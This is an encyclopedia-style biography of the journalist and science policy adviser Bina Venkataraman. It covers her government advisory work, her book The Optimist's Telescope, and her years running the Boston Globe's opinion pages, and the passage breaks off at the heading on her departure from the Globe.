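# Bina Venkataraman: science journalist, White House adviser and former Washington Post columnist

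## Education, science reporting and policy advice, 2002 to 2019

Bina Venkataraman is an American journalist, author and science policy specialist. She reported on science and the environment for newspapers, advised the Obama White House, and wrote *The Optimist's Telescope* (2019), a book about thinking ahead. She later held senior opinion posts at the Boston Globe and the Washington Post, which she left in August 2025. As of December 2026, she is chief investment impact and strategy officer of a philanthropic fund that invests in how the public gets its information in the age of AI. *About Bina*, the biography on her website, gives this job title but does not name the fund.

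### Training

Venkataraman came to science through environmental policy. She earned a bachelor's degree in international relations and environmental studies from Brown University in 2002. From 2002 to 2005 she worked for the Rainforest Alliance, a conservation group, and wrote about coffee farms and tourism businesses that gave people a reason to leave forests standing. She also held a Fulbright, a US government grant for study and teaching abroad.

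A second fellowship, from Princeton in Asia, took her to Hanoi, where she wrote grant applications for a hospital that treated people with HIV and AIDS. She entered the Harvard Kennedy School in 2006 and received a master's in public policy in 2008. *Bina Venkataraman*, a profile from the school's Shorenstein Center, confirms the degree and its date.

### On the science desks

Her newspaper years are harder to date. A common chronology puts her on the science desks of the New York Times and the Boston Globe from 2006 to 2010, but she was a student at the Kennedy School for the first two of those years. *Bina Venkataraman*, a University of Rhode Island alumni profile, dates her departure from the Times science desk to just before a fellowship that began in 2008. She lists a James Reston fellowship at the Times among her awards, without giving its dates. That might account for a short stint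 there during her studies.

Venkataraman held a ten-month fellowship at the University of Rhode Island's Metcalf Institute, which trains journalists in environmental science. It began with coursework and field trips. She measured wind speeds on Block Island, waded waist-deep into rivers and helped bring in oysters during a blizzard. The institute then placed her at the Globe to report on the environment for nine months, a placement that would have ended around the middle of 2009.

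After that she joined the Globe's editorial board, the group that decides the newspaper's official positions, and stayed until 2010. She returned about a decade later to run the paper's opinion side. *Bina Venkataraman*, a speaker profile from the Aspen Ideas Festival, adds a third employer, the Christian Science Monitor, and lists her subjects as science, the environment and public health.

Two jobs later, Venkataraman told the University of Rhode Island that the fellowship had helped her form a mission "to convey science in ways that resonate with more audiences". The government jobs that followed the fellowship involved a good deal of this work, though the audience for the first was very small.

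### Advising the president's science council

In 2010 Venkataraman moved to the Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that Harvard and MIT founded. Its director was the geneticist Eric Lander, a leader of the Human Genome Project. He also co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), and Venkataraman worked for him there too.

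PCAST is a group of about twenty scientists, engineers and executives from outside the federal government who serve without pay. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, led it jointly with outside members. The council takes up questions at the president's request or on its own initiative. A working group consults specialists and drafts a report, then the full council votes on it and sends it to the president with recommendations. The council cannot spend money or give orders to agencies, and the president is free to ignore its advice.

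Aspen Ideas lists Bina Venkataraman as senior adviser to the co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) during Obama's first term, which ended in January 2013. Her own website describes her more loosely as a policy adviser to the council. Under either title, she was a staff member without a vote. Biographical accounts also credit her as co-author of several PCAST reports, but the council issues its reports in its own name, so outsiders cannot tell which passages or ideas were hers.

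### The 2010 report on school science and mathematics

Those accounts link her to reports including *Prepare and Inspire*, which PCAST sent to Obama in September 2010. It covered science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) education in American schools from kindergarten through high school. Lander led the working group with the physicist S. James Gates Jr., so Venkataraman, as Lander's senior adviser, was close to the drafting.

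The council identified two problems, and the report's title refers to both. Fewer than a third of American eighth graders, who are about 13 or 14, were proficient in mathematics and science, and many students who could do the work did not want to continue with it. Ordinary improvements in teaching might fix the first problem but not the second, so the report emphasized teachers who know and love their subject, and experiences outside the classroom.

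Its main proposals came with numbers:

- The country should recruit and train 100,000 new STEM teachers over ten years, with strong grounding both in their subject and in how to teach it.
- A national corps of master teachers should recognise and reward the top 5 percent of STEM teachers already at work.
- The federal government should promote 1,000 new schools with a STEM focus within a decade, 200 of them high schools and 800 elementary and middle schools.
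- A new research agency for education, modelled on the Pentagon's advanced research agency, should pay for ambitious classroom technology.

The council also urged Washington to back the shared standards in mathematics and science that the states were then developing for themselves.

The teacher target had the most influence. Obama adopted it in the State of the Union address of January 2011, calling for 100,000 new STEM teachers in ten years. Most of the organising then happened outside government, where the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation, and other organisations built a coalition called 100Kin10. Each member pledged to train, support or pay for some of the teachers. In 2021 the coalition announced that it had passed the goal. It counted teachers whom its partners prepared, some of whom would surely have entered the profession anyway, so the number it added to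 the workforce is smaller than its count by an unknown amount.

The master teacher corps did worse. In July 2012 the administration announced a plan to start with 50 teachers at each of 50 sites and grow to 10,000 teachers in four years, and it asked Congress for $1 billion. Congress funded neither the national corps nor the education research agency. As often happens with advisory councils, the proposal that went ahead was the one that a president could announce and private donors could carry out without an appropriation.

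Accounts of her council work also mention two later reports. One, from June 2011, dealt with American leadership in advanced manufacturing, and Obama started a partnership of companies, universities and agencies on the subject the same month. The other, from September 2012, covered ways to speed up the discovery, development and evaluation of drugs. The Albright Institute's *Bina Venkataraman*, a speaker biography from Wellesley College, also includes outbreak response in her policy work at the Broad and for PCAST. The biography gives no further detail, but the most likely candidate is the council's August 2010 report on making influenza vaccine faster.

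### The White House climate post

During Obama's second term, Venkataraman worked in the Executive Office of the President as senior adviser for climate change innovation. The usual dates are 2013 to 2015, on leave from the Broad, but neither her website nor the Aspen profile lists the years.

The job followed from the Climate Action Plan, which Obama announced in June 2013. The plan aimed to cut emissions and to build climate resilience, the ability of a community to withstand and recover from heat waves, droughts, floods and storms. Much of the resilience work falls to cities, counties, water utilities and companies, which mostly did not use the large amount of useful data the federal government held.

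The University of Rhode Island interviewed Venkataraman as she started the job and reported that she would lead an effort to make data on the effects of climate change available to communities, companies and citizens around the country. This closely matches the Climate Data Initiative, which the White House launched on March 19, 2014. The university's profile is the strongest link between her and a particular programme, but it dates from the start of her job and describes work she had yet to do. The officials who presented the initiative to the public were John Podesta, then the White House climate adviser, and Holdren, according to a report at the time by AMWA, an association of large public water utilities.

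Borenstein (2014) pointed out in *White House harnesses power of data for new climate change initiative* that the data was already public. However, local governments did not have it in a form they could use. For example, a county that wants to know which of its roads will flood by 2050 needs sea level projections, land elevations and a map of the roads, and different agencies may hold these in different formats. The initiative tackled this problem in stages.

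The government first gathered more than 100 federal datasets, most of them on coastal flooding and sea level rise, on climate.data.gov, a section of its general open data site. It then asked people to build things with the data. NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal weather and ocean agency, ran an innovation challenge on coastal vulnerability to coincide with the launch, as described in *White House Unveils Climate Data Initiative* (2014), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics.

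Companies and international bodies then made their own pledges, and The Living Library's *Climate Data Initiative Launches with Strong Public and Private Sector Commitments* lists several of them. Esri, which makes mapping software used by thousands of city and regional planners, promised to work with 12 cities on free, open maps and apps that state and local governments could use to plan. Google offered one petabyte (a thousand terabytes) of cloud storage and 50 million hours of computing on Earth Engine, its platform for analysing satellite images, and challenged outside developers to build a detailed model of the world's terrain. The World Bank promised a field guide to open data for disaster resilience.

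Before the launch, the White House offices for science policy and environmental quality held a workshop for technologists, scientists and local decision makers from across the country, according to one participant's account (Koy, 2014). Koy, who directed a mapping and data facility at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a demonstration there and called the day "a great opportunity to foster a dialogue" about analysing climate data locally. Koy had a project to promote, so the account is hardly neutral, but the guest list fits Bina Venkataraman's description of her job as bringing together problem-solvers and entrepreneurs from the public and private sectors.

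Later in 2014 the administration extended the initiative to food. In a fact sheet archived by The American Presidency Project, the White House called on private innovators to build tools that would make American and global food systems more resilient. Senior officials met agriculture and technology leaders at the White House the same day. As before, the administration released data, gathered the people who might use it, and collected commitments.

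Those commitments, which included a petabyte of storage and a dozen city partnerships, are not evidence that any town moved a pumping station or rewrote its building code. The approach is also based on the assumption that towns mainly lack information, though many may have a greater need for money.

Obama set up a task force of 26 governors, mayors, county officials and tribal leaders to advise the White House on what communities needed from the federal government. It delivered 35 recommendations on November 17, 2014, according to EESI, an environmental policy institute in Washington. The same day, the White House released an online climate resilience toolkit, built with the task force's input, which covered food, health, transport, water and ecosystems as well as coastal flooding. Venkataraman may well have worked on these too, since she lists support for community resilience among her duties,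 but this is a guess, because she names neither the task force nor the toolkit in her biography.

### The Broad Institute and the classroom

Venkataraman returned to the Broad as director of global policy initiatives and stayed until 2019. She says she built partnerships and coalitions across sectors there, but does not say which. The job is the longest of her career and the least publicly documented. Part of the reason must be that she spent so much of it elsewhere, first at PCAST and then at the White House. She was also writing for newspapers again. Aspen Ideas lists her as simultaneously director at the Broad, lecturer at MIT and opinion columnist for the Globe.

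By her own account, Venkataraman began teaching in 2011 in MIT's programme on science, technology and society. She has also taught at the Kennedy School. Her biographies don't list the courses she taught at either school.

Her online profiles differ on whether she still teaches at MIT and the Kennedy School. Her website appears to present the MIT work as current and the Kennedy School courses as finished. The Albright Institute page lists her as teaching at both, but it also lists her as still at the Washington Post, so it dates from August 2025 or earlier. The more recent Shorenstein Center profile puts both university posts in the past tense and describes her as now teaching editors how to cover AI in Pulitzer Center courses.

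## The argument of The Optimist's Telescope

The Climate Data Initiative rested on the hope that people with better information would make better decisions. Venkataraman came to see this as naive. In a podcast interview with Annie Duke, who writes about decision-making, she recalled thinking that "we just need to unleash all this data". She then found that election cycles, quarterly earnings and an inability to picture the future kept people from acting on it. In *The Optimist's Telescope*, published in August 2019, she tries to explain why this happens and what helps. The title comes from the economist A. C. Pigou, who in 1920 compared people's neglect of the future to looking through a faulty telescope.

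### Prediction and foresight

Venkataraman first distinguishes prediction, which means working out which future will come, from foresight, which she uses to mean acting now on what people know about several possible futures. "We try too hard to know the exact future," she writes in a line quoted in Leading Blog's *The Optimist's Telescope* (2019). She argues that people put too little effort into preparing for the other possibilities.

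As evidence, she cites disasters that came with warnings. In her 2019 TED talk (transcribed in Amara's *The power to think ahead in a reckless age*), she said that before the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa grew, health officials had early signs and tools that showed how it might spread. They acted too late, and more than 11,000 people died. People also stay put when hurricanes approach, despite early and accurate forecasts.

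In the talk she attributes the Ebola delay to a failure of imagination. The book gives a less flattering explanation, which is that leaders of the World Health Organization worried that declaring an emergency would hurt the affected countries' economies. David Rosenthal, a digital archivist she interviewed for the book, quotes the passage in the DSHR's Blog post *The Optimist's Telescope* (2019). The book also describes how Thailand's government replaced its chief meteorologist after he called for tsunami sirens in 1998, because his superiors feared that sirens would deter tourists. Six years later the Indian Ocean tsunami killed more than 200,000 people. In both cases officials had an immediate reason not to act, and a more vivid picture of the danger might not have changed their minds.

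### What people measure, reward and imagine

Her wider explanation does allow for such motives. In the talk, she blames short-sightedness on three mistakes: what people measure, what they reward and what they fail to imagine.

An extract from the book in Time illustrates the measurement problem with the story of a friend who joined a fitness contest at work and added an afternoon walk to raise her step count. The walk took her past a bakery, where she bought a pastry or two each time. Venkataraman calls this "dashboard driving", because a driver who watches only the gauges can miss a cliff ahead. Companies make the same mistake when they focus on quarterly profits, as do schools when they focus on test scores.

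Rewards work against foresight because leaders get credit for cleaning up after a flood but have nothing to show for preventing one. The future is also harder to imagine than the present, which people take in through their senses. They can smell a doughnut on the counter, for example, but have to imagine being in good health in thirty years.

She told a seminar at MIT, reported by Knight Science Journalism (2019), that people prepare more readily for a threat when they hear concrete and colourful details. But in a radio interview, WWFM's *Looking At Earth's Future Through 'The Optimist's Telescope'* (2019), she warned that repeated doomsday scenarios produce despair and can make people value the present even more. She resolves this tension by presenting choices along with the danger, so that listeners see what would follow from each. Having choices is also what she means by optimism, whether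 or not brighter days are coming.

She argues that short-sightedness depends partly on circumstances; if it were simply human nature, none of this would help much. Her evidence comes from variations on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait, typically 15 minutes, and get two. She told Duke that children from poor families in Cameroon waited far more often than German children did. Children also waited longer if they heard that others in the same colour of shirt were waiting, or if the adult had kept earlier promises. These results support her claim but are far from showing that a legislature can learn to wait thirty years.

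### Savers, doctors and courts

The book moves from individuals and families to businesses and organisations, and then to communities and societies. The remedies differ by scale because individuals can sometimes trick themselves into patience, but larger groups usually need someone to change the rules.

One remedy for individuals is to pair a long-term goal with a short-term reward. Britain's Premium Bonds, which the government launched in 1956, pay no regular interest. Instead, savers keep their stake and enter a monthly draw for cash prizes, which gives them something to look forward to while they save. According to a passage quoted on DSHR's Blog, the share of UK citizens who own the bonds has ranged from 22 to 40 percent over the decades, and research by the economist Peter Tufano suggests that people mostly buy into such schemes as a substitute for gambling rather than for other saving.

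Her main example for organisations is the overuse of antibiotics, which breeds resistant bacteria. A hurried doctor can end an appointment by writing a prescription, but the harm falls on other patients years later. In some hospitals, specialists review suspect prescriptions in person with the doctors who wrote them. Venkataraman told GBH (2019) about a cheaper approach, in which prominent British figures wrote to doctors who prescribed too much and told them they were doing worse than their peers. Professional pride gives these doctors an immediate reason to care. In a national trial in England, published in the Lancet in 2016, such letters cut antibiotic prescribing by only about 3 percent.

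For society as a whole, she turns to legal and political solutions. People who are not yet born cannot vote or sue, so today's decision makers face no consequences for harming them. Courts can change this by letting others sue on their behalf, as the Philippine Supreme Court did in the 1990s when it accepted children as representatives of future generations. In an extract published in Grist, Venkataraman (2019) also describes parliamentary committees and ombudsmen for future generations, including a Finnish committee of 17 members of parliament.

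### Red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico

The book's account of red snapper fishing in the Gulf of Mexico shows the mechanism most fully. Regulators first tried to stop overfishing by limiting fishing days and landings. This set off a race, because a captain who held back left fish for the other boats. Crews went out together on the open days, killed and dumped immature fish, and landed so much at once that the price collapsed.

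Catch shares replaced the race in 2007. Each commercial fisher received a fixed percentage of the commercial quota and could catch it at any time of year, sell it or lease it. A share's value therefore depends on the total quota, which regulators raise when the stock grows.

In 2008 regulators allowed a total catch of 5 million pounds, with 51 percent going to the commercial fleet and the rest to recreational anglers. A fisher with 1 percent of the 2.55-million-pound commercial quota could land 25,500 pounds. By 2015 the total catch had risen to 14.3 million pounds and the commercial quota to about 7.3 million, so the same 1 percent share allowed about 73,000 pounds. The fisher could land nearly three times as much without buying any more quota.

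The incentive is weaker than it looks, though, because a fisher who leaves an extra fish in the water gets only 1 percent of the commercial benefit. But the share does end the race to fish, and it gives every holder a reason to support a low total and to want cheats caught. Venkataraman quotes a fisherman, Buddy Guindon, on turning "pirates into stewards".

The catch shares also don't fully explain the recovery. Regulators had cut the total allowable catch from 9.12 million pounds before the programme began, and a fall in shrimp trawling, which kills young snapper by accident, helped as well. Rosenthal adds that it isn't clear whether catch shares were politically possible before the fishery was in serious trouble. If they weren't, the recovery is an example of people responding well to a crisis rather than of foresight.

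### Being a better ancestor

Catch shares work through self-interest, which doesn't motivate people to act for those who are not yet alive. Venkataraman turns to the idea of an heirloom to address this. Her grandmother in India gave her a dilruba, a stringed instrument made for her great-grandfather, the music critic K. V. Ramachandran. She keeps it in her living room but thinks of it as also belonging to the generations before and after her. In the TED talk she says it makes her both a descendant and an ancestor, and she calls seeing ourselves as good ancestors the most powerful way to reclaim foresight.

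An heirloom differs from a legacy in that the next owner can use it. In an article for TED, Venkataraman contrasts a building with the donor's name on it, which stays as it is, with an education fund, which can adapt to what later students need. Each generation may use an heirloom and even change it, but not use it up.

She wants societies to treat forests, fisheries and the climate this way. Her model is a lobster fishery on Mexico's Baja Peninsula, where she spent several weeks with fishers from nine villages. They measure their catch with calipers and throw back small lobsters, which need time to grow, and very large ones, which breed well. A federation of their cooperatives divides up each season's catch and polices the waters, with little help from the government. In the talk, she credits the fishers with protecting the lobster for nearly a century. The Grist extract gives a shorter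 history, in which the cooperatives date from the 1940s and local leaders banded together to protect the lobster only after the abalone population crashed in the 1980s.

Venkataraman also uses the heirloom idea to challenge social discounting, the practice of shrinking future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, $1 million of damage a century from now counts as about $52,000 today, and at 5 percent as less than $8,000. She calls the practice antiquated and would replace it with role-playing and other imaginative exercises. It is hard to see how these could do the same job, because a government choosing between a sea wall and a hospital needs some way to compare them, even if it reveres both. She partly concedes this in the extract, where she writes that societies cannot make everything an heirloom and would still need ways to understand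 costs and benefits.

Venkataraman argues that being a good ancestor also requires remembering the past. In the 1960s the engineer Yanosuke Hirai fought to have the Onagawa nuclear plant in Japan built higher and farther from the sea, because he knew a tsunami had flooded his hometown shrine in the year 869. The plant survived the 2011 tsunami, and local people took refuge there. Venkataraman was still making this argument in 2023, blaming some disasters on "a shallow memory of the past" in a TED Radio Hour interview, according to NPR's *Why some societies successfully prepare for the future* (2023).

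### Technology in the book

Emerging technology is a side subject in the book, and Venkataraman is mostly interested in whether it helps or hurts people's ability to think ahead. She expected tens of billions of sensors by 2020 and worried that they would give people more short-term numbers to chase. She finds virtual reality more promising. She cites an experiment by Hal Hershfield, who studies how people relate to their future selves, in which college students met aged avatars of themselves and then showed more willingness to save for retirement. The experiment measured stated willingness in a laboratory, not actual saving over the forty years before retirement.

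She also wants much more research into clean energy, and suggests in a single sentence that societies might study ways to cool the planet. She again applies the heirloom principle, since later generations would have the knowledge and could decide whether to use it.

According to a passage in Leading Blog's summary, people's future advantage over machines lies in values and judgement. The passage has no quotation marks, so the words may be the blogger's. Her TED speaker profile in *The power to think ahead in a reckless age* (Venkataraman, 2019) mentions both the dangers and the potential of gene editing, but as one of her interests, not as part of the book's argument.

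### Reviews, and the problem of scale

Reviews in major newspapers were favourable. In the New York Times, the economist Robert H. Frank called Venkataraman "deeply informed about the relevant science", praised her storytelling and accepted her central point that people can often overcome impatience. In the Washington Post, Matthew Hutson found the book "wise but not wonkish", though he thought the title demanded too much, since readers need only be realists with an imagination. Book Marks collects both reviews, along with a favourable one from Publishers Weekly. NPR named it one of the best books of 2019. Her biographies say the Financial Times named it a top business book, which seems to refer to the paper's monthly selection for August 2019.

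getAbstract, which summarises business books, predicted that the investors and politicians who most need the book's advice will ignore it. According to Manship Artists' *Can We Talk?*, the broadcaster Christopher Lydon pressed Venkataraman on stage in February 2020 to justify any optimism at all, and she answered with more cases of disasters averted. That does not answer the objection from Rosenthal, who was impressed by her cases but saw great difficulty in scaling each one up to the size of the threat.

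Many of the book's cases support his point. The Baja fishery involves nine villages. Researchers who bred a deep-rooted perennial grain to protect topsoil persuaded twenty farmers to plant it by finding buyers who would pay extra. Japan has hundreds of stone markers that warn of past tsunamis, and the two that people heeded centuries later both stood in small villages. Venkataraman herself concedes in the extract that small size or cultural continuity made the heirlooms easier to keep, and that it is difficult to imagine them springing up often in large, fast-changing societies.

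Her investment example fails to scale for a different reason. Eagle Capital Management, a patient investment firm, earned more than 13 percent a year on average between 1998 and 2018, more than double the S&P 500's return. But Eagle profited because its competitors were impatient. As Rosenthal points out, its results would have been ordinary if every firm had taken the long view.

Other cases did grow large. Premium Bonds reach a good part of the UK population, the prescribing letters went out across England, and more than 30 North American fisheries use something like catch shares, according to her talk. In each case a government or regulator could change the rules for everyone at once, and the people who had to change their behaviour benefited fairly soon, if only by no longer looking bad. Measures like these can therefore spread widely, but climate change is harder because no single authority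 covers all the emitters, and most of the benefit from cutting emissions goes to other people, many of them not yet born.

Rosenthal's second objection may be the more serious one. Venkataraman assumes that decision makers often have the information they need but lack the judgement to use it. However, tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades distorting that information, and better imagination does little to protect people from well-funded lies.

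Venkataraman responds to all this with political remedies. She puts voting first among the choices open to her readers, and the last of the book's five closing lessons is to demand and design better institutions. Institutions built to protect future generations have a discouraging record so far. France's council, chaired by the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, did not last long after a controversy over nuclear testing in the Pacific, and Israel's commission lasted six years. Venkataraman wants such offices insulated from political manoeuvring, but that would require action by the politicians they are meant to restrain.

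## Leading opinion pages at the Boston Globe and writing for the Washington Post

In September 2019, a month after *The Optimist's Telescope* came out, the Boston Globe named Venkataraman its editorial page editor. CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts politics site, reported that the search had lasted more than a year and described her as a perfect fit for the Globe's "lefty editorial page". In *The Boston Globe makes an unconventional hire to run its opinion pages*, the media critic Dan Kennedy (2019) found the choice more surprising, because most people in such jobs come from political reporting and she came from science. He expected the pages to cover more science and more solutions to climate change.

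When she was appointed, Venkataraman said she wanted to bring in more voices from Boston. She also spoke of a responsibility to be "arbiters of credible and level-headed political discourse" in the coming election year. She started in November.

### Who decides what an editorial says

As the Globe's editorial page editor, Venkataraman ran its opinion side, which included editorials, columnists, letters, cartoons, the Sunday Ideas section and op-eds (signed articles, often by outside contributors). The newsroom has a separate editor, and the Globe says its editorial board takes positions and endorses candidates without consulting the newsroom. She reported directly to the paper's owners: John Henry, the publisher, and his wife, Linda Henry, who was then managing director.

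Venkataraman had the most freedom over articles by other people, since she could hire columnists and accept or reject op-eds. For editorials, a board decides the position. The Boston Globe's *What is an Editorial* describes a board of eight members, each with a specialty such as education or health care. They meet daily, do their own research and often question policymakers or academics before deciding. Editorials are unsigned because they state the newspaper's view. The publisher can veto them and usually decides endorsements for high office in consultation with the editor. The page names Venkataraman's predecessor, Ellen Clegg, and the board grew under Venkataraman, so these details may have changed.

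Editorials from her time therefore came out of discussions among colleagues, were often drafted by someone else, and had at least the tacit consent of an owner. She shared responsibility for all of them, but a particular sentence is good evidence of her own opinion only if she defended it in her own name, as she did with the most widely reported editorial of her tenure.

### "A president unfit for a pandemic"

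The Globe published this editorial on March 30, 2020, when the United States had more confirmed coronavirus cases than any other country. The board mainly argued that Donald Trump's administration had wasted about two months, and that much of the coming suffering was preventable. Delay matters early in an outbreak because if cases double every three days, a government that acts twelve days late faces sixteen times as many.

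The extract in Mediaite's *Boston Globe Editorial Board on Coronavirus Crisis* contains most of the charges. The administration developed its own diagnostic test instead of adopting the World Health Organization's, and the test failed. It did not organise a national supply of masks, gowns and ventilators, and it outbid states, including Massachusetts, that were trying to buy their own. It was slow to use the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct factories to make what the country needs. The board also accused Trump of promoting unproven treatments and of reinforcing racial stigma with the phrase "Chinese virus". It concluded that the president "has blood on his hands" and, in a closing passage reprinted by HuffPost, called for "a reckoning for the lives lost" in November.

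At the time, Trump was calling his administration's performance "fantastic", and recent polls showed that most Americans approved of it, according to The Hill's *Boston Globe editorial board says Trump has ‘blood on his hands’*. In the conservative press, RedState's *A Mayor Unfit for a Pandemic* (2020) turned the accusation on Bill de Blasio, the Democratic mayor of New York, and Fox News' *Behind the evolution of Trump's tone on COVID-19* responded to the board's complaint that Trump would not admit "a failing". Those words seemed to come from testimony by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, who had blamed the design of the testing system, not Trump. Fauci had also defended Trump's restrictions on travel from China and Europe.

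The left-wing paper People's World reported that Venkataraman stood by the charge, saying it was no exaggeration because Trump already knew what was coming when he said that the country's 15 cases would soon fall to zero. Evidence for this appeared that September, when the journalist Bob Woodward released a recording of Trump calling the virus deadlier than flu on February 7, 2020, almost three weeks before the remark about 15 cases.

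The editorial is less convincing on the number of deaths. It says most public health experts believed the testing failure would lead to the loss of "thousands if not hundreds of thousands" of lives, a range too wide to count as an estimate. More people also shared the blame than the headline suggests. The surgeon general, Jerome Adams, pointed out that week that governors and mayors held much of the authority to close schools and businesses. Some of them hesitated too.

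The argument resembles the account of Ebola in Venkataraman's book, in which officials had early warnings but acted late. She may well have shaped the argument, but eight or more people who had lived through that March could have reached the same conclusion without reading her book.

### Endorsements and the owners

The pandemic also changed when the board endorsed candidates. Newspapers traditionally wait until just before election day, partly to spare their reporters accusations of bias. In 2020 the Globe endorsed Senator Ed Markey five weeks before his Democratic primary against Joe Kennedy. Venkataraman explained that voters would soon have postal ballots, so primary day was only the last day they could vote.

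The board added twelve short editorials to its endorsement of Joe Biden for president, each for a different kind of reader, such as the religious voter or the disenchanted Trump voter. In *Making endorsements relevant in the digital age*, Kennedy doubted that newspapers can sway a presidential race, but he credited her team with trying something new.

An endorsement in a smaller race caused more trouble. On July 31, 2020, the board endorsed Jake Auchincloss, one of many Democrats running for an open seat in Congress. Readers objected to his record, which included arguing that people had a free-speech right to fly the Confederate flag. The Globe's newsroom reported on the controversies a few days later. Shirley Leung, a Globe columnist who had been interim editorial page editor before Venkataraman, wrote a column backing one of Auchincloss's opponents. Venkataraman arranged to question Auchincloss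 in a public video interview but said the endorsement would stand. He won the primary and then the seat.

The American Prospect (2020) repeated a published claim that the endorsement resulted from family connections between Auchincloss and the Henrys. Venkataraman wrote to the magazine to insist that the board alone had made the decision, without interference from either owner. No evidence has emerged that she was wrong. But the magazine also reported that Linda Henry regularly sat in on editorial meetings, and in a 2022 memo to staff Henry described herself as "a proud Editorial Board member". When an owner takes part in the board's discussions, it is hard to separate the owner's influence from the board's own judgement.

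### What deserves publication

A controversy at the New York Times prompted Venkataraman's clearest account of how she would choose op-eds. In June 2020 the paper published an article by Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, that called for troops to put down violence at the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. James Bennet, who ran the Times's opinion pages, argued that readers should see the arguments of people in a position to set policy, even when those arguments were painful.

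Venkataraman disagreed in a series of tweets, distinguishing provocative opinions, which editors should air, from dangerous ones that already had a platform. President Trump was making the same case from the White House, so in her view the article "neither enriches understanding nor offers new ideas", and did not even break news.

Her test of what an article adds is sensible for an editor with limited space. It is a weaker reason to reject an article by a powerful politician, because a senator's detailed argument gives critics something definite to answer. Bennet lost his job over the episode after it emerged that he had not read the article before publication. James Dao, another Times editor who was involved in publishing it, later succeeded Venkataraman at the Globe.

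### Housing in Newton

According to her biographies, the Globe had two Pulitzer finalists for editorial writing during her tenure. The Pulitzer Prizes' pages confirm this and credit the editorials' writers. The 2021 *Finalist* page lists Alan Wirzbicki and Rachelle G. Cohen for five 2020 editorials on zoning, the local rules about what people may build and where.

The series argued that wealthy suburbs keep poor families out through rules that look neutral. If a town allows only detached houses on most of its land, nobody can build the flats that people on low incomes could afford, so their children cannot attend the town's schools. Newton, a rich suburb of Boston, reserved about three-quarters of its 23,000 residential lots for single-family homes, which had a median price of around $1 million. About 3 percent of its residents were Black, less than half the share in Massachusetts as a whole.

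The board asked Newton's voters to approve Northland, a development of 800 homes on an old factory site, 140 of them subsidised. Opponents worried about traffic, parking and crowded schools. The board replied that the developer had agreed to run a free shuttle to the railway and pay $1.5 million to the schools, and that enrolment was already expected to fall slightly. It also argued that the best reason to vote yes was that the development would bring more children from poorer families into Newton's schools.

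The second demand concerned a state law that required a two-thirds vote of a city council or town meeting to change zoning. On an eleven-member council like Salem's, four members could block a change that the other seven supported. Salem had just lost two housing measures by one vote each. Governor Charlie Baker, a Republican, had proposed requiring only a simple majority. The board had at first withheld its support because the bill did so little, but now urged legislators to pass it without adding other housing proposals.

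Both demands succeeded. Northland won its referendum in March 2020 by 16 points, and Baker's change became law in January 2021. The editorials may have helped, but Baker had introduced his bill two years before the series began, and Newton already had an active housing movement that began with a bitter dispute in 2013 over flats for nine formerly homeless people. The board conceded that new homes would probably not be cheap at first and that decades might pass before the suburbs looked different.

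### Limits on the presidency

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for 2022 names Abdallah Fayyad, the writer of a series published in June 2021 that the Globe called *Future-proofing the Presidency*. It started from the observation that many limits on American presidents are customs, which work only on people who fear being shamed. Every president since Jimmy Carter had released his tax returns, for example, until Trump declined to and suffered no legal penalty. The board therefore wanted Congress to turn customs into laws before a more competent successor exploited the gaps. Among its proposals were these:

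- Presidents should have to sell businesses that create conflicts of interest and publish their tax returns.
- The law against hiring relatives should clearly cover the president, with dismissal as a penalty, because withholding a salary means nothing to an appointee who has waived it.
- Courts should rule quickly on congressional subpoenas, and people who defy them should pay fines.
- The Justice Department should drop its policy against indicting a sitting president, and hold any trial after the president leaves office.
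- A constitutional amendment should stop presidents from pardoning themselves, their senior officials or people caught up in investigations of them.

The last editorial went further and called for Trump's prosecution. It cited his attempts to obstruct the investigation into Russian election interference, his pressure on Georgia's secretary of state to "find" votes, and his part in the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The board took seriously the fear that governments would start jailing their predecessors out of revenge, but replied that France, Italy and South Korea had all prosecuted former leaders and remained democracies. It also argued that a country that sets any limit on presidential crime could hardly say Trump had stayed within it. The board admitted that an acquittal would be the worst result.

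Venkataraman told colleagues in a December 2021 memo that the series had "influenced proposed Congressional reforms". But at least some of the influence went from Congress to the series, since the editorials cite bills that members had already introduced. Kennedy (2022), in *The Globe is named a Pulitzer finalist for editorials about post-Trump reforms*, wrote that nothing had changed and that Republicans would block any reform, though he thought it worth "laying down some markers".

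Events since then have mostly gone against what the board wanted. Federal prosecutors indicted Trump in 2023 over his efforts to overturn the 2020 election, but in 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity for official acts. After Trump won that year's election, the Justice Department dropped the case, citing its policy against prosecuting sitting presidents, which the board had wanted it to abandon.

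### The Emancipator

In early 2021 Venkataraman and the historian Ibram X. Kendi announced The Emancipator, an online publication about racial justice. The Globe's opinion section ran it jointly with the Center for Antiracist Research at Boston University, which Kendi directed. They wanted to revive the antislavery newspapers of the 19th century, which were often published in Boston and mixed reporting with open advocacy. They first wanted to call it The Liberator, after William Lloyd Garrison's paper, but another publication was already using that name.

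The new venture was to combine journalism, opinion and academic research. It was to have a budget of at least a million dollars and no paywall. Venkataraman hired Amber Payne, a television and digital producer, as the Globe's editor for the project, and Deborah Douglas became co-editor. After a newsletter and a slow start, the site formally launched in spring 2022 with essays, videos and comics.

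The Emancipator's name drew criticism from Melvin Miller, who founded the Bay State Banner in 1965 to cover Black communities in Greater Boston. Miller argued that the original Emancipator belonged to well-off white men who set out to free Black people, whereas white people now needed to overcome their own racism. He added that the Globe had not been especially friendly to Black institutions in the city. Kennedy asked Venkataraman for a response, and she referred him to Kendi, who did not reply. Kennedy wrote in *A New York Times editor will take charge of the Globe’s opinion* that there was room for both publications, since the Banner covered local news and The Emancipator published opinion on national questions.

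The project was also in slight tension with Kendi's own theory. In *Stamped from the Beginning*, he argues that slavery came first and that people then invented theories of Black inferiority to justify it. If ideas follow policies in this way, essays are an indirect way to bring about change unless they reach policymakers.

### Leaving the Globe

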